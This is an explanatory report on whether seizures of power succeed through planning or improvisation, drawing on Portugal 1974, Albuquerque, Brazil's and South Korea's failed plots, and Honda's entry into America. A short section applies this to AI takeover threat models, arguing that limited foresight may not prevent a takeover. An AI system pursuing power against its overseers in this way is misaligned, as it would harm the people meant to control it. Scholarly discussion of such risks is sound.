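# Planned and improvised seizures of power in history

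## What it means to seize power and to plan it

To seize power is to take control of a state, territory or organisation against the will of those who hold it, usually within days to a few years. Conquerors, army officers, revolutionaries and corporate raiders have all done it, sometimes against opponents many times their size. People have long disputed whether they succeeded because they planned well, partly because "planning" can mean several different things.

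Two recent cases show that seizing power and planning to seize it can occur separately. In Mali in March 2012, soldiers who had set out to berate the president over a badly run war found that he had fled. By the next morning, Captain Amadou Sanogo was announcing on television that the military had overthrown the government. "Our objective was not a coup d'etat," one of the leaders says in the Daily Herald's *How 1 US-trained soldier led an 'accidental coup' in Mali*. In Brazil, army officers had a written plan, with a code name, to kill the president-elect, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The judge in the case dated the groundwork for a coup to 2021, according to Michigan Public's *Brazil's ex-President Bolsonaro sentenced to 27 years for coup plot* (2025). The plan never went ahead. The judge said this was because the army commander would not support it, Newsday reports.

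Both accounts come from interested parties. A man who has just overthrown a government has reasons to say he never meant to, and the Brazilian judge, Alexandre de Moraes, was one of the plot's intended victims. Two hand-picked cases can't show what usually happens, but they give us reason not to assume that the better planner wins.

### Conquest, coup, revolution, takeover

Four kinds of seizure differ mainly in who does the taking:

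- In a conquest, an outside force takes a territory or state by arms.
- In a coup, people inside the state apparatus, usually soldiers, illegally remove the chief executive.
- In a revolution, large numbers of people outside the state apparatus overturn the government.
- In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company over the objections of its management, by buying shares or winning shareholders' votes.

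Some events fall between these categories. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) classify such events by who was mainly responsible for removing the leader. They count Iran in 1953 as a coup, despite the CIA's involvement, because Iranians removed the prime minister. They exclude the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 because the Tanzanian army brought it about. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* likewise lists invasions that oust a ruler separately from coups.

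Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its makers hold power for at least seven days. By this definition the Soviet plotters of 1991 failed, because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. Still, the rule is easier to apply than one based on whether the plotters got the government they wanted. That would require knowing what they wanted, and coup leaders nearly always profess to want democracy and freedom. The seven-day rule has a drawback for anyone studying planning, because it records whether people took power but not whether they did so in the way, or for the purpose, they intended.

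Powell and Thyne's second coding decision, to leave out plots and rumours, matters even more. They argue that the press often misses plots and that governments invent them to justify repression. The exclusion is sensible for a list of coups, but anyone who believes in planning ought to count plans that collapse before anyone moves as failures. A list without them invites survivorship bias, the error of learning from successes because failures left fewer records or because nobody counted them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, gives conspiracies their own category. Of its 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, 472 are realised coups, 408 are attempts and 281 are conspiracies, which can only include those that came to light.

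Even the line between a plot and an attempt is open to argument. In 2024 the Cline Center reclassified the Brazilian events of December 2022 from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. The following year Brazil's Supreme Court convicted several of the officers involved of an attempted coup.

### Five things that "planning" runs together

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Bratman and the AI researchers Israel and Pollack (1988) give one of the more useful accounts of what a plan is. They wanted to design an agent that could act sensibly with limited time to think, and they noticed that people routinely decide on an end and leave the means for later. Someone might decide to buy a book today without having decided how to get to the shop or which card to pay with. That decision is already a plan because it rules out spending the afternoon elsewhere, even though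 most of the details are undecided.

An aim is the outcome an actor wants, such as running the country, and a route is the specific series of steps meant to lead there. A person may hold an aim for thirty years without a route, and biographers who find early evidence of the aim sometimes write as if they had also found the route.

A template is a sequence of moves that an actor reuses from earlier cases instead of working out a new one. Bratman and colleagues give their agent a "plan library" of such recipes, which amount to beliefs about which actions produce which effects under which conditions. They keep this library separate from the plans the agent has adopted. An officer may know how coups in neighbouring countries went and never intend one. If he forms the intention only on the day of the coup, he can still act quickly, because he can follow a sequence that others worked out years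 earlier.

Preparation means building forces, money, skills, contacts or knowledge without deciding how to use them. It serves many routes to power at once, including routes nobody has thought of yet. But it takes time and tends to attract attention. German prosecutors allege that a group around the would-be head of state Heinrich Reuss had gathered half a million euros and some 380 firearms, and had planned an armed entry into the parliament building. According to CeMAS's *2021 Patriotische Union (Gruppe Reuß)*, investigators came across the group while watching a man its members had contacted.

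The last kind of plan is the contingency plan, a response that the actor works out in advance to something that may or may not happen, such as going to the radio station first if the garrison stays loyal. People have this kind of planning in mind when they compare politics to chess. The number of cases to plan for grows very quickly with each step. If each of ten steps can turn out in two ways, a plan that covers every combination has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, endings.

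Bratman and colleagues describe a less demanding mechanism called a filter override. The agent normally ignores options that conflict with its current plan, but it also carries a list of conditions under which it will reconsider. The list specifies when to reconsider, but not what to do then. It has to be broad enough for the agent to notice when its assumptions have failed, but not so broad that the agent reconsiders at every surprise and loses the benefit of having a plan.

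A bounded agent plans sparingly because it has limited time, knowledge and computation, and cannot examine every possible plan. Thinking longer does not fully solve the problem, because the world keeps changing in the meantime and may invalidate the agent's assumptions. Detailed plans about the distant future are therefore often not worth the effort. This complicates the historical argument, because a conqueror's lack of a detailed route might be evidence of recklessness, or it might be what a competent planner with poor information ought to have chosen.

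Three further terms describe how people act once events are under way. Improvisation is choosing a decisive step only after events have begun, in response to them. Opportunism is acting because of an opening that the actor neither created nor foresaw. Replanning is keeping the aim but adopting a new plan when circumstances change. These often overlap, but a person can replan without an opening, for example because the old plan no longer works.

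### Depth of planning

An actor's depth of planning is how many of the ultimately decisive steps they specified before the first irreversible act, and how far ahead they specified them. In an invented example, Colonel Adler and Colonel Birch live in similar small republics. Each has wanted for years to replace the president, and each does so. In both countries, the same five steps prove decisive, and the rising begins when troops block the airfield.

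| Decisive step | When Adler chose it | When Birch chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the airfield | Six weeks before the rising | That morning, at a sergeant's suggestion |
| Arrest the president | Six weeks before | The night before |
| Broadcast from the radio station | Six weeks before | During the rising, when an engineer offered the studio |
| Win over the garrison commander | During the rising, when he telephoned | During the rising, after the broadcast |
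| Pay the soldiers' wages | Six weeks before | Nine days later, when the money ran out |

Adler had specified four of the five steps. He planned the wages just over seven weeks before they fell due, which was nine days into the new regime. Birch had specified two of the five, the arrest the night before and the airfield a few hours ahead at most. Adler and Birch had the same aims and had held them for equally long.

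The count includes only the steps that mattered, so a plan does not score higher for being longer. If Adler also wrote thirty pages about the ferry port and the port played no part in the seizure, those pages add nothing to his score. Vague instructions do not help either. "Secure the capital" is closer to an aim than to a step. A fair test of whether an instruction counts as a step is whether a subordinate could have carried it out without asking what it meant.

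Depth is a rough measure, good enough to tell Adler from Birch but not for much finer distinctions. Someone has to judge which steps were decisive, and that person already knows the outcome. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, will push the judge towards steps that look like parts of a design. Failed attempts are even harder to measure, because no chain of steps led to victory. The best one can do is to look at the steps that decided the failure (in Brazil, apparently, getting the army commander's consent) and ask whether the plan had dealt with them.

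### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a conquest in the sixteenth century and to a bid for a company:

1. Was the aim fixed beforehand?
2. Was the route fixed beforehand?
3. Which of the decisive steps did the actor improvise?
4. Which advantages existed already?

If the answer to both opening questions is yes and few steps were improvised, the strategy was deliberate, meaning that the actor intended a pattern of action beforehand and carried it out as intended. If the pattern formed without anyone having intended it, the strategy was emergent. Cases in which the actor had a firm aim but left the route open or discarded it fall somewhere in between, and there may be many of them.

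The question about existing advantages helps avoid crediting improvisation for success that had other causes. The president may have sent his best troops to a distant border, making Birch look like a more gifted improviser than he was. Birch would then have had a local advantage, which is superiority at one place and time held by a side that is weaker overall. Or the garrison commander may have cared little for either man and only wanted to avoid being on the losing side. That is a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice is to join whichever side the others will join. One convincing broadcast can then bring over a whole army, and how well it works depends heavily on what the listeners already believed about the president's chances.

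### Why the question matters for AI

Part of the debate about AI risk concerns the same issue. It starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means, such as power, useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this usefulness alone does not show that an agent will seek power. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written when GPT-3 was a leading AI model, doubt instead that AI would be able to take over. They treat taking over the world as a goal that requires planning over long periods and across many agents. They argue that the real world is too chaotic for very elaborate strategies to be worthwhile, so an AI system with long-term goals would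 have no insurmountable advantage over people with good short-term AI tools. Their point about chaos is plausible, and it fits what Bratman and colleagues say about detailed plans for the far future, but it counts against a takeover only if a takeover needs that kind of plan. Limited foresight is less of a safeguard than it seems if people have repeatedly seized power with a firm aim, a borrowed template and a readiness to use opportunities, though it is somewhat more reassuring if those people relied mostly on advantages they already had.

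### Where the views part

Some argue that people take power by careful planning, and that apparent luck is often preparation that outsiders failed to notice. Others argue that strategy forms in action, and that the plan described in later accounts is a tidied version of what happened. Military doctrine fits neither view neatly, since armies plan at great length but expect their plans to fail. A third group gives most of the credit to circumstances, and thinks a different captain or revolutionary might have done just as well.

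The most basic disagreement is over whether foresight improves the odds of success or whether, beyond a modest amount, it only adds detail that events make irrelevant. Those who think it adds little still have to explain why some actors succeed more than once, and a common answer is that they can follow a template instead. Whether a template can be used elsewhere is also disputed, because a method may have worked only under the conditions of one country, and an imitator would then copy the visible moves without those conditions. All of these disputes depend on a record that may be unreliable. Winners wrote much of it, some to show that they had foreseen everything and others to show that they had intended nothing, and many losers left no account.

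## The view that power is taken by careful planning

People who credit planning usually start from the fact that a few hundred conspirators cannot beat an army in an open fight. They infer that conspirators who win must have worked out where a small force would have the most effect and got it there before anyone could respond. Curzio Malaparte and Edward Luttwak each built a theory of the coup on this reasoning.

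### Technique and speed

Malaparte, an Italian journalist and member of the Fascist party, published *Technique du coup d'État* in Paris in 1931. He claims that capturing a modern state is a technical problem, and that political conditions matter much less than revolutionaries suppose. His hero is Leon Trotsky, who helped lead the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917. In the book, when party colleagues object that they cannot win without the trade unions and a general strike, Malaparte's Trotsky answers that insurrection "is not an art, it is an engine", which only technical experts can start or stop. In the English edition from Tikhanov Library, Malaparte adds that Trotsky would have used the same tactics if the situation in Russia had been different.

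Malaparte's example of failure was the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, when troops under General von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin and proclaimed the right-wing official Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. A general strike brought them down within days. Malaparte blamed Kapp's ignorance of technique. He thought liberal governments were lucky that their enemies, like them, saw revolution as a matter of police organisation.

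One could as easily draw the opposite lesson from Berlin, where workers and civil servants refused to cooperate with Kapp largely because of his politics. Malaparte is also a poor witness. According to Tikhanov Library's *Coup d'État*, he presents his eight cases partly as dramatic dialogues, so the line about the engine is better evidence of his own views than of Trotsky's. De Diego (2017), a Spanish critic, finds the book closer to a literary caper than to a rigorous manual. If Malaparte were right, later coup-makers would need less planning, since they could copy the technique.

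Luttwak made a more careful case in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), much of which can be read as an explanation of why coups need planning. He says a coup consists of "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", as quoted in Sizzltek Wiki's *Coup d'État*. The plotters then use that segment to remove the government's control of the rest. A small group can do this because officials and soldiers are used to obeying whoever gives the orders.

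Plotters are vulnerable because they control almost none of the state's strength when they begin. Luttwak thinks the worst danger comes after they have shown themselves and before they have the authority of a government. In that interval they have to take over the machinery of the state while already using it to control the country. Resistance within the state encourages resistance in the country, and vice versa. Luttwak emphasizes speed because this chain reaction could defeat the coup. Secrecy also matters, because every extra recruit might talk.

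Plotters have fairly good reason to decide things early. Once the coup begins, they have little time to deliberate and may have no safe way to consult each other, so each group has to know its task already. But secrecy limits what they can plan. They cannot hold a full rehearsal, and they cannot ask every commander whether he would obey without alerting some who would not.

Luttwak holds that a good plan works only under certain preconditions, among them a centralised government and political participation confined to a few people. Kirkus Reviews' *COUP D'ETAT by Edward Luttwak* notes that he lays down no rigid rules. In 1979 Luttwak wrote that people had often told him plotters were using his book, but that he knew of only one proven case. That coup went very well at first and then failed, with many deaths.

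The political scientist Naunihal Singh disputes Luttwak's assumption about how coups work. According to War on the Rocks, Luttwak treats a coup as a kind of battle, which the more competent side will probably win, whereas Singh treats it as a coordination game among officers. Planning might still help in Singh's account, but mainly by changing what officers expect each other to do.

### Portugal, 25 April 1974

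The Portuguese coup of 1974 is one of the best examples for the planning view. The officers behind it wrote their plan down beforehand, so nobody has to infer it from the result. They also had a recent failure to learn from.

Their organisation, the Armed Forces Movement, began in September 1973 as a protest by mid-ranking officers over promotion rules. Within months it had turned against the dictatorship and its long wars to keep the country's African colonies. On 14 March 1974 the prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, dismissed the two most senior generals, António de Spínola and Francisco da Costa Gomes, after they stayed away from a loyalty ceremony. Two days later an infantry regiment at Caldas da Rainha, north of Lisbon, sent a column of about 200 men towards the capital. The other units it was counting on did not move. The column turned back, loyal troops surrounded its barracks, and the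 government arrested about 200 people.

The movement put Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho in charge of the next attempt, which he had about a month to plan. The failed attempt in March had given him an idea of how the government would respond, and he wrote an operations order that assigned units their objectives in Lisbon and elsewhere. A colleague planned the communications. They used radio broadcasts to start the operation. At 22:55 on 24 April, a Lisbon station played "E Depois do Adeus", that year's Portuguese entry for the Eurovision Song Contest, as the signal for units to get ready. At 00:20, another station played José Afonso's "Grândola, Vila Morena" to confirm that the operation was going ahead.

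Over the next few hours, most of the plan went as written. Rebel troops took the main broadcasting stations and the airport, and a cavalry column under Captain Fernando Salgueiro Maia drove in from Santarém and occupied the square where the ministries stood. Carvalho followed events from a command post in a barracks on the edge of the city.

Other events that mattered were not in the order. The movement broadcast appeals for people to stay at home, but thousands came out, climbed on the vehicles and handed soldiers the carnations that gave the revolution its name. Their presence probably made it harder for anyone to defend the government by force. When a loyal brigadier ordered his men to fire on Maia's column, they refused, which Carvalho could hope for but not arrange. The rebels had also not taken the secret police headquarters, and agents there shot into a crowd and killed four people.

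The surrender departed furthest from the plan. Caetano had taken refuge in a barracks of the National Republican Guard, which Maia surrounded. Caetano would not hand over power to a captain and asked for a general. Spínola was not a member of the movement, but he got its authorization by telephone and went to accept the surrender. He then became head of the governing junta, although many of the officers had wanted Costa Gomes. Spínola and the movement quarrelled over the colonies almost at once, and he resigned as president that September.

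The officers had specified perhaps half of the decisive steps about a month ahead, by the measure of depth used here: the signal, the broadcasters and the occupation of the centre. They had not specified the refusal to fire, the crowds or who would receive the surrender. A defender of planning could fairly answer that the written order covered so much that Carvalho and Maia had attention to spare for surprises. The plan was also more useful for taking power than for deciding who would hold it.

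### Albuquerque's ports

A coup lasts a day or two, so it may make planning look more effective than it is. The career of Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed the Portuguese possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, is a better test of planning over years. Portugal had at most a few thousand men in the Indian Ocean and could not hold much land. His predecessor, Francisco de Almeida, preferred to rely on the fleet and warned that each new fortress would weaken it. Albuquerque thought that a few well-chosen ports would let a small kingdom control a very large trade. He wanted Malacca, which commanded the passage to China and the spice islands; Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf; and Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea. The fleet would also need a base in India.

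This was a real plan, and parts of it were older than Albuquerque's governorship. In 1505 King Manuel had instructed Almeida to build a fort near the entrance to the Red Sea. In 1507 Albuquerque had forced Hormuz to pay tribute and begun a fortress there, but he had to leave after several of his captains deserted him.

Albuquerque chose Goa as his base late. In February 1510 he was sailing up the Indian coast with about twenty ships, by the usual account bound for the Red Sea, when Timoji, a Hindu privateer captain and an ally, urged him to attack Goa instead. Timoji told him that the city was poorly defended and that enemies of Portugal were fitting out ships there. Albuquerque took Goa almost without a fight. In May the army of Bijapur, the sultanate that had ruled the city, drove him out, and the monsoon then trapped his fleet in the river for weeks. He returned in November with reinforcements,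 including ships that the king had meant for Malacca, and stormed the city, which Portugal kept until 1961.

Albuquerque took Malacca in 1511, at the second assault, after withdrawing from the first. He had good information about the city, partly from Portuguese prisoners who had smuggled letters out. Chroniclers report that he had set out that year for the Red Sea and turned east because the winds were against him. At Aden in 1513 his men tried to scale the walls, but too many crowded onto the ladders and the ladders broke. He withdrew and never took the city. In 1515 he returned to Hormuz and had the vizier who controlled its young king killed. He finished the fortress he had begun there eight years earlier and died that December.

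Albuquerque therefore got two of his three choke points and a base he had found along the way. Without the third, Portugal never managed to close the Red Sea for long, and spices kept reaching Egypt by the old route. He had decided on his aim and the kind of place he needed, but winds, allies and chance did much to determine the order of his conquests. "Replanning" describes this better than either "planning" or "opportunism". His plan still mattered a great deal, since another commander might have heard Timoji's suggestion and seen only a city to plunder. The plan may have been somewhat less clear at the time than the sources suggest, as one of the main accounts, the *Commentaries*, is by Albuquerque's son, who had good reason to make his father's career look coherent.

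### Two plots that reached court

Portugal and Albuquerque are examples of success, chosen because they fit the view. Failed plots are usually much harder to examine, but judges in Brazil and South Korea have recently had to decide what two groups of plotters intended and how long they had intended it.

Brazil's plotters put much of their plan in writing. According to the accusation, as reported by Itabira Online, the assassination plan, Punhal Verde Amarelo ("green and yellow dagger"), also provided for killing the vice-president-elect, Geraldo Alckmin. The plotters also had a draft decree for President Jair Bolsonaro to carry out the coup. El Cronista reports that a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro and seven others in September 2025 by four votes to one. Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025) recounts that the panel convicted five more people in December, including Mário Fernandes,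 a retired general. Fernandes had admitted writing the assassination document but described it as his own thoughts typed up. Bolsonaro's former aide Mauro Cid testified that he had witnessed the planning. Defence lawyers attacked contradictions in his statements, according to Patriolino and Strickland (2025).

The judge, Alexandre de Moraes, traced the plot back to 2021, which makes it sound more thoroughly planned than it was. Before the election of October 2022, the plotters mainly cast doubt on the voting system, which in the terms used here is mostly preparation. The plans for the decree and the killings date from the weeks after Bolsonaro lost. Both plans depended on the army commander's support, which he never gave.

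On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, a crowd stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court in what seems to have been a second attempt to win the army's support. According to Brasil de Fato, Moraes said in March 2025 that many defendants had confessed that the riot was meant to make the authorities call in the army to restore order, and that the rioters would then persuade the soldiers to depose the government. The plotters had changed their plan, but they still had no way to make the army join them.

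The South Korean attempt lasted one night. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances. Within two and a half hours of the declaration, the Assembly had passed a resolution demanding an end to martial law, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

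In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason* summarises the judgment and describes the planning in unusual detail. The court found that Yoon decided on 1 December, two days beforehand, to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary. He left the details to his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. Kim planned troop deployments to the Assembly, the election commission, a polling organisation and the opposition's headquarters, and he read out a list of 14 people to arrest. To keep the plan secret, he gave several commanders only indirect hints about their missions, and they had to guess the rest. The two police chiefs whose men were to seal off the Assembly learned of the operation on the day it took place. Neither Yoon nor Kim had planned when the troops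 would withdraw.

The plan failed at the vote. The court found that Yoon and Kim sent the troops to stop the Assembly's members from meeting, so they knew that the Assembly was the obstacle. But the troops did not keep enough members out, and the head of the Assembly's security guard quietly let some through while officially restricting access. Kim's secrecy probably hurt him here. Luttwak wants both secrecy and speed, but officers who are unsure what their orders mean are unlikely to act quickly.

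The participants did some of their work after the declaration. In November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld findings that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, took part by pressing ministers to sign the decree and signing a proclamation after the fact to hide legal flaws. It cleared him over what he had done beforehand and returned the case to the High Court, as reported in Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial in ex-PM Han's insurrection* (2026).

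Prosecutors and the district court disagree about how long Yoon had been planning martial law. The special counsel Cho Eun-suk concluded that preparations began by October 2023, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* (2025). The court did not accept this. It could not date a notebook the prosecution relied on, and it thought Yoon's remarks over dinners with Kim might have been mere grumbling. It also found the measures "too crude and poorly prepared" to have been planned for long. Cho's team appealed. A separate special counsel team has since reported signs that a military counterintelligence unit was preparing for martial law in the first half of 2024, but it gave no specifics, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel finds signs of martial law preparations since early 2024* (2026).

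A second case complicates the two-day finding. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court ruled that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea in autumn 2024 to create conditions for martial law. The court said the flights were meant to provoke the North, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The two rulings are compatible if Yoon already wanted martial law and was looking for a pretext weeks before he settled on a date and method, which would mean he had long held the aim but planned very little. The High Court is due to rule on the insurrection appeal on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

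In these trials, prosecutors seeking the death penalty have reason to argue for long premeditation, and defendants have reason to deny it. The district court gave the lack of sophistication as one of its reasons for choosing life imprisonment. Still, lawyers have tested the evidence in court, which is not true of most accounts of coups.

### Were they just bad plans?

An admirer of Luttwak could reply that neither plot counts against his view, because neither was carefully planned. Yoon's commanders did not know what they were supposed to do, and Bolsonaro's circle had drafted a decree without securing the army.

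The reply may well be right, but it's too easy to make, because almost any failed plan looks careless afterwards. If people judge plans by their results, good plans always succeed by definition. The Seoul court reasoned similarly when it took crude measures as evidence of short planning, though people can also plan badly for a long time.

To test the claim properly, researchers would have to set the standard for a good plan before looking at outcomes. They could collect documents that plotters wrote before they moved, remove the names and results, and ask readers to score the plans on criteria such as whether each person had a specific task and whether there was a fallback if a key person refused. They could then see whether plots with higher scores succeeded more often, counting those that never got started. A fair sample would be difficult to find because most plotters avoid writing things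 down, and the surviving papers come disproportionately from failed plotters whose homes the police searched and successful ones who were proud enough to publish.

The two Portuguese risings offer a rough substitute, since the same movement attacked the same government twice in forty days. The attempt with a detailed order succeeded and the hasty one failed. But Carvalho also had more units committed in April and knew more about the government's defences. Perhaps the order mattered mainly because it gave officers confidence that others would move too. If so, the comparison supports Singh about as well as it supports Luttwak.

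In South Korea, the flaw was visible beforehand. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so anyone planning the operation could have known that a quick vote might defeat it. The charge of bad planning therefore does not depend on hindsight. It fits Brazil less well. The plotters needed the consent of a man who did not want to give it, and a more detailed plan would not have changed his mind. A better planner would probably have called off the attempt. If so, careful planners may seem more successful partly because they abandon hopeless attempts, which are then never counted as failures.

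## The view that strategy forms in action

In Portugal in April 1974, perhaps half of the decisive steps were unplanned. Some writers on strategy think this is usual. In their view, people act, see what works and do more of it, and the strategy is the pattern that results. The Canadian management scholar Henry Mintzberg did the most to develop this idea. He studied companies and public bodies rather than conspirators, so his evidence comes from settings where failure is much less dangerous.

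### Intended, deliberate and emergent

Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, define a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. An observer can therefore look for a strategy in what an organisation did, without first asking what its leaders intended. The leaders' intentions are the intended strategy, and the pattern in the organisation's actions is the realised strategy. Realised strategy is deliberate where it matches an intention and emergent where it formed without one. Intentions that were not carried out are unrealised strategy.

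Albuquerque's career gives rough examples of all three kinds of strategy. His capture of Hormuz was deliberate, his plan for Aden went unrealised, and his choice of Goa as a base was close to emergent.

A perfectly deliberate strategy must meet three conditions. The leaders must have had precise intentions before anyone acted. Practically everyone in the organisation must have shared or accepted those intentions. And nothing outside can have interfered, so the environment must have been predictable, harmless or under the organisation's control. Hardly any real strategy meets all three. Conspirators have particular trouble with shared intentions, because they hide their plans from many of the participants. Perfectly emergent strategies are also rare, because they require consistent behaviour without intention.

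A deliberate strategy need not succeed, and Yoon's martial law did not.

Mintzberg and Waters describe eight types of strategy, which run roughly from the most deliberate to the most emergent:

| Type | Where the pattern comes from | Deliberate or emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders state precise intentions and enforce them with formal controls | Most deliberate |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader has a personal, often unwritten vision and can change it | Mostly deliberate |
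| Ideological | Members share a vision and hold to it firmly | Mostly deliberate |
| Umbrella | Leaders set limits or targets, and others decide how to act within them | Partly each |
| Process | Leaders control hiring and structure but leave the content to others | Partly each |
| Unconnected | One part of the organisation goes its own way | Emergent for the organisation, perhaps deliberate for that part |
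| Consensus | Members adjust to each other until they converge | Mostly emergent |
| Imposed | Outside forces dictate what the organisation does | Most emergent |

The umbrella strategy suits leaders who know what they want but can't control or foresee everything their people will face. One example is NASA in the 1960s, which had a fixed target, a landing on the moon, and left thousands of specialists to settle the rest as they solved technical problems. Mintzberg and Waters call this strategy deliberately emergent because the leaders choose to let the details form without them. If someone steps outside the boundary the leaders have set, they can pull that person back, wait to see what happens, or move the boundary.

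This is the closest the theory comes to fixing the aim while leaving the route open, and armies practise a version of it called mission command. It works only if the people carrying it out know the aim. Plotters who keep their own commanders guessing, as Kim Yong-hyun did in Seoul, can't expect them to improvise usefully.

The entrepreneurial type may better fit a small expedition in which one person makes most of the decisions, because the leader can change course without consulting anyone. But a leader who never wrote the vision down can later describe it to suit the outcome, which leaves historians with little to check.

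### Honda in America

The standard example of emergent strategy is Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market. Honda set up a subsidiary in Los Angeles in June 1959, and its American sales rose from 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965. It supplied 63 per cent of the country's lightweight motorcycles by 1966 and had 43 per cent of the whole market by 1974, according to *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016). British manufacturers' share fell from 49 per cent of the American market in 1959 to 9 per cent in 1973.

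The British government hired consultants to explain the collapse, and in July 1975 it published the Boston Consulting Group's *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry*. The consultants thought Honda had won on cost. Honda had learned to make small motorcycles cheaply by making them in very large numbers. It could then cut prices and sell more, which lowered its costs further. Later it did the same with larger machines. Classic Bike Hub's *Boston Consulting Group's Report* says British firms had mostly pursued short-term profit. It also says the consultants' findings persuaded the government not to give further aid to Norton Villiers Triumph, a leading British manufacturer.

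The consultants had good evidence that prices fell as Japanese output accumulated, first for small models and later for large ones. They had much less evidence that anyone had planned this, and according to Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, most of it came from a personnel director who said that Honda asked prospective dealers about their share of the local market. The price curves would have looked the same whether Honda's managers had designed the strategy in 1959 or arrived at it without a plan.

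In 1984 the American management scholar Richard Pascale published a very different account, based on interviews with the executives who had gone to Los Angeles. Kihachiro Kawashima, who ran the subsidiary, told him they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". Kawashima had proposed a target of 10 per cent of American motorcycle imports. His superior in Tokyo, Takeo Fujisawa, approved $1 million for the venture without examining the target or discussing profits.

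The team arrived with 300 motorcycles, and headquarters expected the larger ones to sell best. By September they had sold eight of their largest type, the Dream. By the spring of 1960 they had about 40 dealers and were selling 100 motorcycles a month, but the larger models' clutches failed and their engines leaked oil under American riding, and Kawashima had to recall the faulty machines. That left him with the 50cc Super Cub, which his superiors had not expected to sell well and ordinary motorcycle dealers did not much want. Team members had been riding Super Cubs around Los Angeles on errands, and people had started asking about them. The team began placing them in sporting-goods shops, hardware stores and lawnmower repair shops.

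Even the advertising was partly an accident. *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success* (Kay, 2004) retells a version in which a University of California undergraduate came up with the slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" on a summer assignment. In 1963 the subsidiary's head of sales had to talk Kawashima and the treasurer out of a rival campaign.

### The quarrel over Honda

Honda's story suited Mintzberg's broader case against strategic planning. In *The design school*, Mintzberg (1990) criticised the idea that a chief executive should work out an explicit strategy by conscious thought and then have others carry it out. He objected that this separates thinking from acting. A firm often can't tell what it is good at until it has tried something, but this approach expects it to settle its strategy first.

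Igor Ansoff, one of the founders of corporate planning, replied the following year in *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's 'The design school'* (Ansoff, 1991). He said the attack was flawed in both method and fact, and that Mintzberg's claims did not match what firms were observably doing. He accepted that trial and error could work where change is slow, but thought a firm needs to think ahead when its surroundings change faster than it can learn. Mintzberg answered in "Learning 1, Planning 0", arguing that a proper planning process would have eliminated the Super Cub at the outset.

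*The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (1996), by Mintzberg, Pascale and colleagues, returned to the dispute. Michael Goold, a contributor who had co-written the consultants' report, defended it by arguing that an industry in crisis had needed advice for managers rather than a history. Mintzberg thought this made matters worse, since managers would learn the wrong lesson from a false account of what Honda had done. He denied recommending random experiments, but thought others should do as Honda's team had done and put themselves where the market could surprise them.

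The strategy scholar Richard Rumelt thought neither side had proved its case. In his view, the consultants had assumed intention without demonstrating it, while Pascale had shown that the first steps were improvised, but a coherent logic could still have guided Honda's expansion over the following two decades. Mair (1999), in *Learning from Honda*, complained that theorists had forced the company into one-sided theories when it seemed unusually good at combining opposites. Kay said that "only the naive will believe either account." He suspected that the people Pascale interviewed had been laughing at him, and he doubted that anyone could separate luck from design even with hindsight.

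Kay may be too pessimistic, because Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron later found evidence that narrows the question. They interviewed Takayuki Kobayashi, the last survivor of the founding team, and used recordings that Honda had made of Kawashima in 1998. Kobayashi confirmed that Fujisawa left the team to make its own decisions. But the team did not take every opportunity. Around the spring of 1960 the retailer Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half as many motorcycles as Honda sold in America that year. Kawashima refused without asking Fujisawa. By 1964 he was also demanding that dealers pay before delivery, although some threatened to drop Honda.

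Fujisawa had made similar choices in Japan. He gave up a large and profitable customer for Honda's engines because he did not want the customer's production plans to dictate Honda's. He sold through bicycle shops instead of established motorcycle dealers, and then made the shops pay in advance. Kawashima had worked under him since 1951 and said that before doing anything he would ask himself what Fujisawa would do.

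Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron conclude that decisions of this kind were neither clearly deliberate nor clearly emergent. In this report's terms, Kawashima was following a template. He had no route for America, but he had seen how Fujisawa dealt with distributors and could use the same method with distributors there. The evidence for this reading is two decisions, both chosen because opportunism explains them poorly, and a loyal pupil's recollections more than thirty years later. Still, the reading explains why Kawashima turned down a large order he badly needed, even though he had no plan.

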